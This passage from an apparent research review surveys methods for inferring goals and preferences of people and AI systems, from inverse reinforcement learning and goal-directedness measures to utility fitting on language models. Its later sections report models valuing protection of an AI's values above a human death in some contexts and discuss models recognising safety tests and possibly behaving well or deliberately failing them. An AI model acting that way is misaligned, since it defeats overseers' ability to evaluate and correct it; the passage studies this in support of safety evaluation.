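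One reply is to model each known bias explicitly, as Evans and his co-authors did. This is reasonable for biases that psychologists can measure in separate experiments. But any bias left out of the model still ends up in the inferred preferences, and human error is probably too varied for a model ever to include every bias.

Better data would address part of the problem. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) separates the reward people would act on after deliberation from how much attention they pay and what they choose by default. Suppose a reader picks the longer of two answers 80 per cent of the time. The reader may think longer answers are better, or skim both and assume that length means quality. The paper proves that comparisons alone cannot distinguish such explanations, even with more comparisons or a larger reward model. An experiment could help, as moving the water port would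 for the mice. Researchers could ask some readers to check both answers carefully before choosing, and see whether the preference for length disappears.

Asking people which of their goals they endorse provides evidence that their ordinary choices don't, but their answers aren't conclusive either. People claim goals that sound good, and someone who always means to read serious novels but always enjoys thrillers may be wrong about wanting to read the serious novels. The goals a person endorses can also depend on when they are asked, such as before or after dinner.

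The most practical reply to Christiano is that an assistant may not need a complete account of anyone's values. When a person's quick choices agree with their considered ones, revealed preference is a reasonable guide. When they conflict, the assistant can ask the person what to do, preferably when the temptation is not in front of them. A reward model fitted to all the choices together would average the two kinds and hide the conflict.

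## Can the goals of an AI system be inferred from its behaviour?

The developers of an AI system usually know what reward they used to train it, but the system may not pursue that reward. If they train a robot only in mazes where the water port is on the left, it may learn to turn left instead of seeking water, and they may not find out until the port moves. Similarly, an assistant trained on people's choices may have learned something that merely coincided with what those people wanted. Its behaviour is one source of evidence about what it learned.

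### Agent or device?

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a system has a goal and infers what it is. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) ask whether it helps to describe the system as having a goal at all. They build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a thing by its mechanism and explaining it by its beliefs and desires. Newton's laws predict the path of a falling stone better than the assumption that it wants to reach the ground does. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "it heats when the room is too cold" and "it tries to keep the room warm" are about equally simple descriptions.

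Their method compares two mixtures of hypotheses. The first contains *devices*, which react to their immediate situation by a fixed rule with some randomness. The second contains *agents*, each of which heads for a goal and makes mistakes at some rate. If the two are equally probable at the start, then

P(agent) = P(actions | agents) ÷ (P(actions | agents) + P(actions | devices))

The researchers tried this on a grid with four balloons as possible goals. A device's next move could depend only on its last move and the kind of square in front of it. The table gives the negative log-likelihood of each whole path, so lower numbers are better.

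| Path | Device | Agent with one goal | Agent that can switch goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | – |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | – |
| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | – |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 92.1 | 30.3 |

The direct path is about 940 times as probable under the agent hypothesis as under the device hypothesis. The last row matters most here, because it shows that a system that changes its goal looks like a device if the only alternative is an agent with one fixed goal, but like an agent if the model allows the goal to change.

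The result also depends on which devices are included in the comparison. A device that could react to the direction of the nearest balloon would predict the direct path well. If the devices include every possible computer program, some contain the agent's whole planning procedure, and the agent hypothesis can then be favoured only by a limited margin.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but measure how much a goal improves predictions. They call the measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). For a policy π and a utility function U, which plays the part of the reward function,

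MEG(π, U) = the maximum over β of the average, under π, of the sum over all decisions of [log π_β(a | s) − log(1 ÷ the number of possible actions)]

Here π_β is the Boltzmann policy for U, and β sets how strongly it favours actions with higher value under U. Choosing the best β allows for differences in skill, so a system that often makes mistakes can still score above zero.

In their example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it with probability 0.8. The utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best β is log 2, because the model then also predicts that the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The average log-probability of the mouse's move is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, and one that moves at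 random has an MEG of zero. Since β can be negative, a mouse that goes away from the cheese 80 per cent of the time also has an MEG of 0.19. A high MEG therefore suggests that the result is not an accident, but does not show whether the mouse wants the cheese or is avoiding it.

When the utility function is unknown, the score is the highest MEG of any function in a set of candidates, so the choice of candidates can decide the result. If they include rewards for the actions themselves, every policy without randomness gets the maximum score. HIQL's rewards are this flexible, so a mouse with rigid turning habits would score as high as one heading for water. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces. The score can also be too low if the candidates leave out something the system's goal depends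 on. A robot that fetches whatever its user names will look less goal-directed than it is if the utility function can't depend on the instruction, just as a thirsty mouse looks inconsistent under a model that doesn't include thirst.

The score has other weaknesses. Calculating it requires running other policies in the system's environment, which may be impossible or take too much computation. It also depends on where the system spends its time, so two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores. The score is also lower for easier goals. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid world, the best policy's score for reaching it fell, because more policies would have reached it by chance.

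### Recovering a language model's reward

A language model writes by choosing one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In inverse reinforcement learning terms, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. There are too many possible texts to list a reward for each one, so researchers calculate the reward from features of the text.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried to recover a reward they already knew. They trained two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. To recover this reward, they used a *maximum margin* method, which adjusts a weighted sum of features until the trained model's non-toxic outputs score well above toxic outputs from the original model.

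The recovered rewards classified 84 and 89 per cent of the test sentences correctly. When the researchers used these rewards for a new round of training, the smaller model's probability of toxic output fell from 12.4 to 6.2 per cent, slightly below the 6.7 per cent achieved with the original reward. The larger model hardly improved with either reward.

These results show that the recovered rewards detect toxicity, but it is less clear that they reveal the trained models' goals. The training examples in the main experiment seem to be comments that people had already labelled, used as a stand-in for a model's ideal behaviour. Both recovered rewards also agreed with the labels slightly better than the true reward did, which would be odd if they were faithful copies of it. The researchers also directed the method towards toxicity by pairing toxic text with non-toxic text. Someone auditing an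 unfamiliar model would not know which pairs to choose, and pairs that differ only in toxicity can't reveal a reward for flattery.

Here too, many rewards fit the same behaviour. Eight versions of the smaller model's reward performed similarly, although some mainly penalised toxic sentences and others mainly rewarded harmless ones. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) therefore estimates a probability distribution over reward functions, and a wide distribution shows the auditor that many of them fit the behaviour. Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, concentrate on the pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or almost equally. *IR³* (2026) looks inside a recovered reward for signs of *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward without doing what its developers wanted.

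All of these methods assume one reward function. *PRISM* did separate robot recordings into several reward functions, but people were controlling the robot. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) suggests why a search for several goals in a language model could fail. It treats a model's answers as a mixture of hidden strategies, with a hidden variable representing the strategy. It finds that standard training can reproduce the answers while ignoring this variable, because the original network already produces the whole mixture. A new training objective that gives more weight to the points where the original model is uncertain recovered strategies that matched the known ones on test problems. A strategy for solving a problem isn't a goal, but a method that looks for hidden goals would have to overcome the same obstacle.

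### Fitting utilities to choices

Researchers can also ask a language model to choose between outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 models and 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". The model had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers asked each question in both orders. A model that always answers "A" when it has no preference then chooses each outcome half the time, which counts as indifference. They fitted each outcome x with an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x):

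P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both spreads are 1, the model chooses x about 76 per cent of the time.

The largest models were consistent in their preferences. Fewer than 1 per cent of their sampled triples of options formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. In larger models, a simple readout of internal activity also predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities.

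The most controversial results were *exchange rates* between lives. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, appeared to value one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American lives. The researchers calculated these rates by fitting the utility of N lives as a × log N + b, and the logarithm can turn a mild preference into a large ratio. Suppose a is 0.3 for both countries, the spread of every utility is 1, and b is higher by 0.69 for one country. The model would then choose one life from the favoured country over one from the other only 69 per cent of the time, but the exchange rate would be exp(0.69 ÷ 0.3), or about ten to one. A forum discussion, *frontier llm race sex exchange rates*, quotes Mazeika as saying that the rates come much closer to one when models can reason before answering. Utilities fitted to instant answers may therefore be a poor guide to a model that reasons first.

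These models also faced no consequences for their answers. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. More capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences here too. They were more inclined to choose the short version of a task when the task was tedious, such as alphabetical sorting, than when it was creative. All 20 avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. The pooled effect implies that models would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14 per cent of the time. Several models also strongly favoured one position in the list of options, which the researchers had to correct for.

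A utility function can predict an AI model's choices very well and still have no detectable effect on its other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities that predicted 94 per cent of seven models' held-out choices. They then gave the models writing tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their work was judged the best. Work done for an outcome the model ranked highly beat work done for a low-ranked one only 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models had room to improve, because a direct appeal for effort produced the better piece 77 per cent of the time. They may not have believed in the sponsor, but their work got worse when the promised outcome was plainly harmful.

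Goals inferred in one setting are more convincing when they predict behaviour in another. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) fitted utilities to language models' play in three games about shared resources. The utilities combined a player's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. They estimated these preferences together with likely flaws in planning, such as looking only one step ahead or repeating the last action. A model fitted to one game helped to predict play in the others, while preferences measured with standard economic tests did not do so consistently. This is a practical way to separate rewards from planning, though it works only for the flaws included in the model.

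### Preferences that change with the task

The clearest evidence that preferences vary with context comes from Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. They asked five language models to choose between 50 outcomes in five contexts: writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog, or just answering the question. They fitted a separate utility function for each context.

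The broad order hardly changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. Saving lives stayed above receiving money, for example. But 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest. In school essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in video blogs and for none in the other three contexts. In a related test on countries, changing the context had a much greater effect than rewording the question.

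Trhlik and colleagues conclude that such preferences belong to a model in a context, not to the model as a whole. The model resembles a mouse with several intentions, except that the researchers set the context themselves and did not have to infer it. As with thirst, a single utility function that takes the context as an extra input would describe the same choices. The results also do not show whether the context changes the model's preferences or only its estimate of what the user expects, since a choice that suits a school essay may not suit a video blog.

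### Experiments that are impossible with mice

A language model's input records everything the model can observe, whereas a recording of a mouse's path leaves out much of what the mouse can observe. Experimenters can also stop a run at any point, copy it and continue it a hundred times. If the text so far determines the language model's intention, these continuations provide repeated choices made under one intention, which mixture models need and experiments on mice rarely provide. If the language model instead settles on an intention at random after the copy is made, the continuations will mix choices made under different intentions.

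Experimenters can change an AI system's surroundings just as freely. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B find its way to a goal on 300 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model was not relying on a habit such as going right. Rosenberg and colleagues could make a similar check on only four mice.

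The researchers also added a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of the model's wrong moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short, the model collected a useless key in 67 per cent of runs. Success rates alone would not have shown this attraction to keys. A reward map fitted to these paths might well show a second goal at the key, but the attraction could instead be a habit learned from texts about games, where keys usually matter.

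The model also made more mistakes on larger and more crowded grids. From behaviour alone, an observer can't easily tell a lack of skill from a lack of interest in the goal, so Arghal and colleagues trained separate networks to read the model's internal activity. These networks recovered a rough map of where the model and the goal were, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. Some wrong turns may therefore come from errors in the model's internal map of the grid, which is hard to test in a mouse.

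Finding information in a network's activity doesn't prove that the network uses it, so changing the activity provides stronger evidence. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports a pattern of activity that predicts which tasks a model will choose. The pattern responds differently to a task when a new persona changes how the model evaluates that task, and strengthening or weakening the pattern changes the model's choices. This intervention resembles the experiment in which Richman and colleagues activated thirst neurons, but researchers can repeat it on exact copies of the same model.

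### Tests as a sample of behaviour

An AI system might recognise an experiment about its goals and behave differently because of it, which a mouse is unlikely to do. By late 2026, evaluators had found that some of the most capable language models often consider whether they are in a safety test. This doesn't show that they behave differently as a result, but it makes good behaviour in tests harder to interpret. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with unwanted goals could behave well, or deliberately fail a test, when doing so serves those goals.

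Suppose an intention is active in one of every 1,000 ordinary conversations. If evaluators examine 3,000 such conversations at random, they have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one in which it is active. But if the intention is never active when the system classifies the situation as a test, recognisable tests will miss it, however many are run. Checking against held-out data will not reveal the problem, because those data come from the same tests.

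The same thing can happen without any deception. Researchers usually measure a model's preferences by asking a bare question, but Trhlik and colleagues found that this format's results differed more from those in the other contexts than the results of any format except the Reddit post. Similarly, the goals that researchers inferred for the labyrinth mice depended on which parts of the night they took data from.

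Evaluators can reduce the problem by studying records of ordinary use, or by replaying real conversations with one detail changed. They could also look for internal activity that tracks whether the system classifies a situation as a test, suppress it and run the same test again. A change in behaviour would show that the original result depended on that activity. If nothing changed, the system might behave the same way whether or not it is being tested, or the researchers might have suppressed the wrong activity.
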